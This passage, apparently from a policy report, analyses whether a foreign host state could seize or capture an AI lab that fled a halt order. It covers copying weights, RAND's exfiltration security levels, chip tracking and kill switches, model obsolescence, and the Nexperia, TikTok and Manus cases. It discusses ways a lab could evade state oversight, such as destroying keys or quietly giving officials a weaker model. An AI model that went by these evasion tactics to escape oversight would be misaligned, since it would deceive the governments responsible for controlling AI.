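The researchers resemble Kobrin's manufacturers with fast-changing technology, so their bargaining power should decline slowly. But those manufacturers also benefited from belonging to global networks, and a project that has defied its home state may lose access to much of its own network. India's experience also suggests that good technology may not protect a company from a determined host. Kobrin and Vachani both measured ownership, so neither study would detect a host that left the company's shares alone but demanded a copy of the weights.

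An AI project also can't assume that its own risk matches the low rate of expropriation since 1980. Companies avoid countries where they expect expropriation, and they often buy insurance or bring in local partners where they have doubts. The rate therefore reflects investments that somebody judged safe enough to make. A project with only one willing host might have to go there even if an ordinary investor would stay away.

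Investors in the record could also usually ask their home governments for help. Jensen and colleagues studied 34 disputes in which the investors never had to file an expropriation claim with the World Bank's insurer, usually because the host changed its position. Most of these hosts were worried about their reputation or under pressure from the IMF, the World Bank or powerful governments. The sample contains only disputes that ended without a claim, so it can't show how often such pressure works. A project that had fled its home state couldn't count on that state's help.

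Other gaps in the evidence make it hard to say whether the true risk is higher or lower. Case studies favour famous seizures such as Chile's, which makes hosts look worse than they usually are. The counts cover only developing countries, so they give no rate for a rich haven such as Austria.

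## Which weights and chips could a host seize, and could it use them?

The better a host could run a seized project by itself, the less it has to concede to the owners. Police can reach the weights and chips by walking into the data center. The host could copy the weights within hours, but they would soon fall behind newer models. The chips would keep working for years, though almost no host could make more of them.

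### Where the weights sit

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They are stored in files on disks. To answer a question, a computer loads them into the memory of AI chips, which use them to calculate the answer. A company normally has several copies, because it trains the model, experiments on it, uses it internally and sells access to it. Some copies may be abroad even if the company stays at home. Brookings notes that answers arrive faster when the chips producing them are near the users, whereas training can happen almost anywhere.

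*Encryption* scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects weights on a stolen disk or in transit between data centers, but it protects a model in use much less, because ordinary chips have to work with the unscrambled numbers. A newer technique, *confidential computing*, keeps the weights scrambled everywhere except inside a sealed-off part of the hardware, which gets the key only after a check confirms that it is running approved software. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technique not yet ready for production use.

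RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to "military takeover". Many defenses work best against a remote thief working in secret. Such a thief has to send terabytes out over a network that the company monitors, and the company can limit the transfer speed. If the machines holding a 2-terabyte model could send out only one megabyte a second, copying it would take about 23 days without interruption, and a single alarm in that time could lead the company to stop the transfer.

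A host's police can copy the files on the spot or carry the disks away without using the network, and an alarm won't stop them. If the files are encrypted, they can threaten whoever holds the keys with prison. Confidential computing would hold out longer, since employees need never see the decrypted weights. But a government that controls the building can take the hardware to a laboratory and work on it for months. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret, but RAND warns that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil.

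On RAND's five-level security scale, a level 1 system can probably stop amateurs, a level 3 system can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and a level 5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could reach level 5 yet, and some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder such an operation. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that work on level 5 is under way. A lab that reached it would still have prepared mainly for spies and thieves.

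One level 5 measure could help against a host. RAND's benchmark calls for keys that nobody can recover through a backdoor, so if a project destroyed its keys in time, the police would be left with files they couldn't decrypt. The project would have to do this within minutes, and its staff would then have to answer to the police on site. It would also lose the model unless it had a copy elsewhere.

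### Copying compared with taking a mine

If a host copies a project's weights, the project loses exclusive control of the model but can keep selling access as long as it can still reach its own copy. Kennecott, by contrast, lost the El Teniente copper mine altogether.

A host loses less by copying a model than by taking over a mine. Chile had to run its seized mines well to profit from them, and the seizure was public. A government that copies a model can let the project keep working and paying taxes. The threat of losing future investment deters many hosts from seizing foreign projects, but it doesn't deter copying that a host expects to keep secret.

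A host also can't convincingly give a model back. Unlike a government that returns a mine, a host that returns a model may still have a copy, and no inspector could prove otherwise. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A settlement after a seizure could therefore include money, but it couldn't restore the project's monopoly on its model.

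A refugee project is more exposed than this suggests, because it may have no copy of its model outside the haven. Its home state may have sealed the data centers it left behind. If police in the haven then locked the new data center, the project would lose its model and be in much the same position as Kennecott.

### Running the model without its makers

According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights needs only its *architecture* and enough chips to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the numbers in the model fit together. An expert might be able to work it out from the weights themselves, and a host that seized a working data center would probably find it in the software there. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, or less than $7 for a million words. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly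 cost $78 million.

A host with competent engineers could probably have a seized model answering questions fairly quickly, since running somebody else's model is already routine. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the publicly known frontier Chinese models are free to download. People with enough chips can run them without the developer's help. RAND also lists deployment by a separate organization on its own premises as one of the ordinary ways to use a model.

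Maintaining the model is harder, because the engineers would have to fix faults, block new ways of tricking it and adapt it to jobs its makers hadn't planned for. They would have some material to work from. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Much of the remaining know-how is in code, documents and messages, which police could seize in the same raid, but the rest is known only to the researchers.

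The free models also limit what a host gains by seizing the project's weights. The host can download a free model without breaking any promise, so a seizure gains it only the project's lead over the best free model. That lead might be large at first, but it shrinks as developers release better free models.

### Taking over the chips

In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy, a technology fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the Gulf states' means of leverage over the United States included seizing chips, freezing payments and returning to Chinese suppliers. Winter-Levy also expected the Gulf to keep depending on advanced chips that, for now, only the United States could produce at scale.

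A host would usually leave seized chips where they are, since they already have power and cooling there. How easily the chips can be moved matters mainly if the host wants to sell them. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a single processor about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

A host could find buyers for seized chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The true figure is unknown, because the estimate includes a guess at how much smuggling investigators missed. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses trade and company records to identify likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments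 through Southeast Asia. The host could also keep the chips and rent them out. In Transformer, Pilz suggested that Middle Eastern countries could give Chinese customers access over the cloud, or train models and send those to China.

Chips are also more flexible than weights because they can run any model. A host that seized the chips but failed to get the weights could load a freely available model the same day. It would still lack the frontier model it had hoped for, but it would have gained a very expensive computer without paying for it.

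The host can't replace chips that fail. If 5 percent failed each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a cluster of 100,000 would still have about 77,000 working chips after five years. The software already on the machines would keep working, though the host would presumably lose the maker's updates and technical help. Brookings notes that losing a cooling system, transformer or generator can take a whole cluster offline, but the host could probably buy replacements from more than one country. A supply cut-off would therefore weaken a seized cluster slowly, and newer chips elsewhere would probably put it further behind than breakdowns would.

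The United States has already used its position as supplier. Transformer relayed a report that Microsoft was still waiting for licences to ship some components for its deal with G42. Smuggling weakens the threat to withhold more chips after a seizure, but doesn't remove it. The estimated 450,000 chips smuggled over two years come to less than a fifth of what the planned Abu Dhabi campus could hold.

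If a project has fled the United States, the same threat might do little to deter the host, because Washington would probably have already cut off the host's chip supply as punishment for taking the project in. But Washington could offer to lift the ban if the host shut the project down or handed over the weights, which would give a host that depends on American chips a reason to turn on the project.

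### Tracking chips and switching them off

In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to require location checks on exported AI chips. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop smuggling to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a way to verify whether exported chips had gone to "destinations of concern". Commerce could choose among methods such as periodic inspections and electronic checks. Negotiators were considering including the act in the annual defense bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a set of chip bills.

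The leading electronic method for locating a chip measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server. Signals in fiber-optic cable cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. Servers in several places can narrow the location further. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, judged this method, backed by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible option. It also found significant shortcomings, and expected the checks mainly to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

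Chip tracking seems technically feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia representatives had responded to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". In December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

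This location check would do little against a host that seizes chips and leaves them in place. The chips would still be in the approved building, answering signals at the usual speed, so the check would show nothing wrong. The check would help only if the host moved the chips or sold them on.

Switching chips off from a distance would be a stronger threat. In 2025 Foster was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act doesn't go that far. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". *Geofencing* would make a chip work only in permitted places. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes methods for restricting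 where a chip operates as mature, so the obstacles may be more political than technical. For now, a host can reasonably expect seized chips to keep running.

That might help a refugee project. If the home state could switch off American chips anywhere, it would probably switch off the project's chips as soon as the project defied the halt order, long before any host considered seizing it.

### How fast a seized model ages

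A host that seizes a model but can't improve it falls behind as rivals release new ones. One measure of how fast models improve is the *time horizon* used by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

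Suppose a host seized one of these models and froze it. Over the next 12 months, the frontier would double 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 times, and

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

so the host's model would be about ten times behind. It would still manage 27-hour tasks, while the best new models would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. This assumes that the trend continues, which is a lot to ask of any exponential curve. In January, METR (2026) had estimated slower doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and about 197 days over its whole series. The result depends heavily on which figure is right:

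| Doubling time | Behind after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 131 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 48 times |
| 197 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |

The measurements behind the trend are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The errors in individual horizons therefore matter little here, because the calculation depends only on the doubling time. If the 3.6-month figure is also off by less than 10 percent, the seized model would trail by a factor of 8 to 13 after a year.

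A tenfold gap in time horizon can be small or large, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past the easier range, so a tenfold gap today is probably large.

A model that falls ten times behind over a year can still do everything it did at the start, such as translating documents or writing routine software, so it remains more than a tenth as useful. It loses value where it has to compete with newer models. Paying customers will go to better models, and a network that newer models have already checked for weaknesses will be harder to break into. A host that wants cheap office work might be happy with the same model for years, while one that wants a military advantage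 would need the next model almost immediately.

The host's rivals would also find it easier over time to match the seized model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could train a model as good as the seized one a year later with roughly a third of the computing power. If a competitor released such a model for free, the seizure would have gained the host only a head start.

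A host might slow this decline by using the seized model to help build its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The uncertainty is wide, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also had its full staff and all its chips, so a host's engineers would probably get less help from the same model, but they would still get some.

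### When a halt stops everyone else

All of this assumes that other companies keep releasing better models, which they would if a halt order covered only one company. The June 2026 order left Anthropic's competitors free to carry on, so if a project fled an order like that, its model would fall behind newer ones as quickly as usual.

If many countries enforced a halt together, new models would stop appearing, including the free ones, and the seized model would stay near the frontier for as long as the halt held. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is worth 30 to the host in its first year. If newer models cut its value to a third every year, it is worth about 45 in total over five years. If a worldwide halt keeps its value steady, it is worth 150, even if the host gains no new skills.

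Seized chips might keep their value too, because countries enforcing a halt would probably restrict the sale of new ones. So a broader halt would make it more tempting to seize a project that escaped it. The project would also have fewer places to go, since most possible havens would have joined. Secret development or a crumbling agreement would weaken this effect, and a host that expected the halt to last only a few months would have much less to gain from keeping the model.

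### What strengthens the host's hand

Whether the weights or the chips would improve the host's outside option more depends on what the host already owns. A Gulf state with its own large data centers would gain more from the weights, which it could copy quickly, perhaps secretly, and run on its existing chips. A country with little computing power would gain less from the weights alone, though it might need only a modest number of chips to run the model for its own government. Seized chips would stay useful to it for longer than the weights, since they could also run free models released later.

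The dangerous combination is weights and chips together in a working data center. A host that seized both could run a frontier model for a year or more without the project's agreement and without buying anything from abroad. It still wouldn't have the next model, which is the project's main source of leverage.

The value of seizing a model's weights depends partly on timing. If next year's model will be ten times better on METR's measure, a host has a good reason to wait and seize that one instead. Rapid improvement can therefore delay a seizure without making the project safe. The host loses this reason to wait if progress slows or the project prepares to return home.

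The project's ability to offer new versions matters most when rivals elsewhere are moving fast, because a host that falls a year behind loses most of its advantage. Under a worldwide halt, the host could already have the best model in the world on its own disks. The project could still offer it a better one, but the host could refuse without falling behind its rivals.

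## How could a host take control without seizing the project?

A host that raided the project would get its current model but might lose the researchers who would have built the next one. A host that wants both has a reason to leave the company intact and take control of its decisions instead. If this goes far enough, it becomes *indirect expropriation*, in which the owners keep their title but government measures remove their control or most of the company's value. Each measure can look like ordinary regulation, and some may in fact be ordinary regulation.

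### From a licence to a veto

The sequence below is hypothetical, although governments have used most of the steps on other industries.

The host would probably start with a licence. The project needs permission, if only for the building and the grid connection, and the host can attach conditions such as safety reports, advance notice of large training runs, or an official working in the project's office. Through these conditions, the host learns what the project has, which it needs to know before it can make serious demands. The project's best defence is a long-term licence with a complete list of conditions, so that adding one takes a new law. The project has to secure these terms before it moves, because afterwards it would be negotiating with the authority that can close its building.

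The host could next use a lawful-access order, which compels a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Police use such orders to read suspects' emails. A host could use one to get customers' conversations, the training code or the weights, and could forbid the project to tell anyone. The project could go to court, or it could set up its systems so that nobody in the haven can hand over what the order covers. The second option works only if somebody outside the haven holds the keys, and a project that has moved everything may have nobody there.

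The host might also require the project to take a local partner or sell the state some shares. The information and control this brings matter more than the dividends. A partner or state with a seat on the board can see the company's plans, including any plan to leave, and a *golden share* gives its holder a veto over major decisions even if it pays no dividends. The project could offer shares without votes, or look for local investors who don't depend on the government. But selling a stake may not stop the host from taking the rest. Kennecott sold Chile half of its copper mine and lost the other half four years later.

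Once officials know the model well, they may want to use it ahead of paying customers. A priority rule could reserve a fifth of the project's chips for the government, or put its requests first in an emergency. The project can instead offer the government a contract for a fixed amount of computing at a fixed price. The contract needs to exclude any emergency clause that lets the government decide what counts as an emergency.

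A host could slow the project by limiting its power supply, which takes no knowledge of AI. If speed falls in proportion to power, a training run that takes 90 days at full power would take 150 days at 60 percent. The utility could blame a heatwave. A two-month delay is long when METR's measure of model ability doubles in under four months. Some US developers now build power plants beside their data centers, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A project abroad could do the same, but the fuel would still have to cross the host's territory.

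A veto over releases gives the host the most control for the least effort. By delaying approval, officials could use a new model for months before anyone else had it, and they could hold back the project's income until it agreed to other demands. A home government can do much the same, as the US order on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. The project could ask for a rule that a release is automatically approved if officials don't respond within, say, 30 days.

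These steps work partly because they are small. In the earlier bargaining example, a project that had already moved would get 55 by staying and 10 by leaving. Five demands that each took away 8 would reduce the 55 to 15, which is still more than it would get by leaving. If the project bargained over all five together, it could refuse some of them, so the host has a reason to raise them one at a time.

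### Two states, one building

Brookings is concerned that host states could gain the same kind of leverage over the United States. If much of the US AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, host states could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the United States would struggle to escape it because relocation is so expensive. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but doubts that AI sites will ever be that concentrated.

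The August 2026 paper mainly sets out questions, and Brookings plans to compare countries' access laws in later papers. For now, the case that hosts have leverage rests on reasoning about costs, without a measure of any particular host's leverage. That reasoning applies more strongly to a refugee project than to the United States, which can at least build more data centers at home.

A host's leverage also depends on who runs the data center. Under international law, a state can regulate what happens on its territory and can also give orders to its own companies operating abroad. An American company's data center in Malaysia is therefore subject to claims from both governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2025) estimates how often this happens, using public reports on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States.

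| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total value. The United States has an estimated 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent and concluded that the US government might have a legal hold on about 76 percent of the world's capacity.

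That figure is rough because it uses money as a stand-in for computing power, Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals. Over a third of the investment is unassigned, so the true American share could be higher. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because the operator has to cooperate and the host's police are closer.

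The table shows that a project taking refuge abroad would face an awkward choice of operator. An American operator would keep the project within the US government's reach, while a local one would give the host authority over the land, the operator and probably the power company. An operator from a third country might weaken both governments' positions, but such companies ran almost none of the investment in the sample.

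### Nexperia

The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how far a government and a court can go without taking ownership of a company. Nexperia, which grew out of Philips, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

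On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, unused since 1952, against Nexperia. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited signs that the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly moved money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Production could continue, but the minister could block or reverse the company's decisions. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reports that the order also barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year.

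The next day, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes inside companies, went further in a case brought by some of Nexperia's own board members. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with decisive authority, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Dutch government says it had no part in this. Wingtech took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court and complained, according to Just Auto, that the judges had ruled in a single day without hearing its side.

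In February 2026 the chamber kept these measures in place and ordered an investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* denies that the measures are expropriation, because Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of the votes. That may be right in Dutch law, but Wingtech could no longer run the company.

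China retaliated in October 2025 by stopping exports of Nexperia's finished chips. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, so the halt soon alarmed Western carmakers. China began allowing exemptions after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on October 30. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order, calling this a constructive step, but the court's measures remained in force.

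By then the company was splitting in two. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, is suing in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. Nexperia is also suing Wingtech, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

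On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the business and allowed the court-appointed officials to look for new investors. Wingtech puts the possible fines at up to €300 million. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials want it to keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate anyone and say nobody has decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Nexperia's interim chief executive said in November that the company's two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

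The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025) reports that the Dutch government said Wingtech was planning to move European production to China. That this set off the intervention is the most worrying detail for an AI project. In bargaining theory, the ability to leave protects a project, but a host that sees it preparing to leave may step in while there is still something to keep.

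Wingtech also had the backing of its home state, which a refugee project would not have. China could retaliate because most of the finished chips came from a plant there.

Pressure from other countries also mattered. The Dutch government was trying to get Nexperia exempted from a US rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The court-appointed officials now argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the business because of export controls in several major countries. A host may therefore push owners aside to keep a company acceptable to other governments. If an AI project had defied the US government, its host would have that motive from the start.

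### TikTok

The United States put similar pressure on TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, without placing anyone inside the company. The first attempt, an executive order in August 2020, failed in the courts. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's US business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million US users.

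ByteDance argued that a sale was impossible and that the law violated free speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, accepting the government's concern about how much data TikTok collected on Americans. The app went offline for several hours. Trump then took office and repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration worked on a deal.

When the deal closed in January 2026, a new joint venture took over the American app's data, content moderation and recommendation algorithm. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent ceiling, along with the advertising and shopping businesses. Vice President JD Vance had valued the US business at around $14 billion, which many analysts thought was low.

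The US government didn't have to enter TikTok's offices, because it could threaten the companies TikTok depended on. An AI project depends on even more companies, including a chip supplier, a power company and perhaps a landlord. The shares went to investors the government found acceptable rather than to the government itself, which makes the result look more like a business deal than a nationalization.

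TikTok did hold out for more than five years, partly because banning an app that half the country used would have been unpopular. China could also influence the deal because it had put recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020, and ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to the new venture instead of selling it. A newly arrived AI lab with customers mostly abroad would have neither protection.

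Companies normally go to the Netherlands and the United States because property is safe there. In both cases the law let the owners appeal, learn the official reasons and keep a stake, but it didn't let them keep control. Both governments were dealing with Chinese owners at a time of rivalry with China, so a haven might be slower to act against a project it had invited. But a project that chooses a rich democracy for its courts should expect them to have more effect on how it loses control, and what it gets in return, than on whether it loses control.

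### Soft nationalization in a small haven

Writers on AI policy call it *soft nationalization* when a government gradually gains control of AI labs that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review argues that this will happen in stages in the United States. First, the government would learn what labs are doing through reporting rules and model tests. Then it would gain a say over risky releases and who may use a model. Finally, it would tie the labs into defense work and direct some of their computing capacity. The government would seriously consider a takeover only if all these steps failed or a crisis struck, because a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability and the constitution.

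The early stages of this kind of control have begun in the United States. In 2023 the government used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day channel for showing new models to the government before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing, but several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access anyway.

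One weakness of the argument is that "capture" covers so much. Drug companies need approval for every product and banks must submit to inspections, but hardly anyone says the state has nationalized them. Reporting rules alone don't amount to capture. The term fits better once officials can overrule the company on what the model does and who gets access to it.

The argument also depends on the host having technical expertise and buying power, which the United States has and a small haven may not. US agencies can test a frontier model, and the Pentagon is a valuable customer. A small country might have only a few dozen people who could tell whether a safety report was honest. If it demanded the project's best model for government use, the project could deliver its second best, and the government might not notice for some time.

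Even China, with its many engineers and strong hold over private companies, faces limits. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel labs to cooperate more easily than Washington can, but that it can't make them do good research, because a lab that loses its best people or spends its time reporting to officials may fall behind. A small haven would reach this limit sooner.

But a host needs little expertise to stop a project. It can withhold a licence, cut the power or block a release without knowing how the model works. Directing the research or running the project without its staff takes far more skill. The earlier bargaining numbers suggest that being able to run the project is worth much more to the host than being able to stop it. The host got 45 out of 100 when the project could still salvage 10 by leaving. If the host can reduce that 10 to zero by blocking the chips from leaving,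 its share rises only to 50, whereas the ability to run the project alone raised it to 75.

These figures assume that both sides can wait equally long. A project that is losing customers every week would settle for less, and so would a small country that had come to rely on taxes from the project. Still, the figures suggest that a small host country could fairly easily get money, early access and a veto, but would find it much harder to make the project serve its own purposes.

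The host could try to get the expertise from outside. The TikTok deal gave Oracle the job of checking the algorithm, and a host could hire a technology company to watch over the project, though many qualified companies are American and subject to US law. It could also use AI models to read the project's code and records, which should get easier as models improve. Or it could invite a larger state to send engineers in exchange for a share of the access. The project would then also have to bargain with a second government, which had made it no promises.

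## Could a host stop the researchers from leaving?

A host that can't run a project by itself could try to keep the people who can. Almost any government can do this, since anyone leaving the country has to pass its border officers. It is harder to get good research from people who want to leave, although some governments have done it.

### How exit bans work

To impose an exit ban, an authority usually puts a person's name on a list, and border officers turn that person back at the airport. The person can keep living at home and working, so a ban takes little effort from the government. A court, prosecutor, ministry or security agency may issue the order, depending on the country. Common grounds are a criminal investigation, an unpaid debt or national security. Some bans have a fixed length, and others last until a case ends, which can take years.

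Where courts are strong, someone banned from leaving can demand reasons and ask a judge to lift the ban. *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi, 2026) reports that Algeria's security agencies issue bans without formal judicial oversight or a clear route of appeal. It also describes a doctoral student at Leeds University whom Saudi Arabia imprisoned for tweets supporting women's rights, then banned from travelling for eight years after release. These examples come from a free-expression group that studies journalists and dissidents, so they show how governments can keep people from leaving, but not how often they do it to engineers.

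### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty in force since 1976, gives everyone the freedom "to leave any country, including his own". This right protects foreigners as well as citizens. A state may restrict it only by law and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. Any restriction must also be consistent with the treaty's other rights. In a declared public emergency, a state may suspend the right as far as the situation strictly requires.

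The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, read the national security exception narrowly in 1999. It said that restrictions have to be proportionate, and that a state can't stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. By that reasoning, knowing how to train a frontier model wouldn't be enough either. A government could easily argue that the exception covers AI researchers anyway, and the committee could criticize that government but couldn't force it to let them leave.

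More than 170 states have joined the treaty. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Malaysia, where an AI project might seek refuge, have not. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. Membership is still a weak guide to how a host would behave. Algeria and India are both parties, and Zawahir and colleagues report that officials in India stopped a photojournalist from flying to New York to collect a Pulitzer Prize.

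### Manus

The closest AI case involves Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that Meta promised to end all Chinese ownership and close the Chinese operations, and that most employees were already in Singapore.

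China announced an investigation in January 2026. In March, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned two Singapore-based co-founders of Manus to Beijing, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao. Officials asked them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they couldn't leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) reports that the founders could still travel within the country. Fortune (2026) adds that Beijing routinely imposes such bans on people it may investigate.

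On April 27 the commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons and told the parties to withdraw. Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) relayed a report that early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to pay $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

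By early September Manus was independent again under its founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Neither the company nor the Chinese government seems to have announced whether Xiao and Ji can travel.

So China undid an American company's completed purchase of a Singaporean one. The exit bans probably helped, since Manus was worth much less to Meta without its founders. But Beijing had also issued a formal order, and Meta earns a lot from Chinese advertisers, so it is hard to tell how much the bans added.

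The case is seriously limited as a precedent for capture by a host state, because China was the founders' home state. The host was Singapore, and nobody has reported that it acted against the company. Manus also wasn't fleeing a halt order. The case is closer to a home state pulling back a project that had left, and its most direct lesson for researchers in exile is to decline meetings in the country they came from.

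A haven could still do what China did when it used two people inside its borders to gain influence over a company outside them. If a refugee project kept a spare copy of its weights abroad, the haven could hold the staff who knew the passwords until somebody handed the copy over. This would work even if the staff did no more research.

### China's exit rules

China has since written exit bans for technology cases into its regulations. State Council Order No. 841, in force since September 15, 2026, lets the authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving on the grounds below, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

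| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
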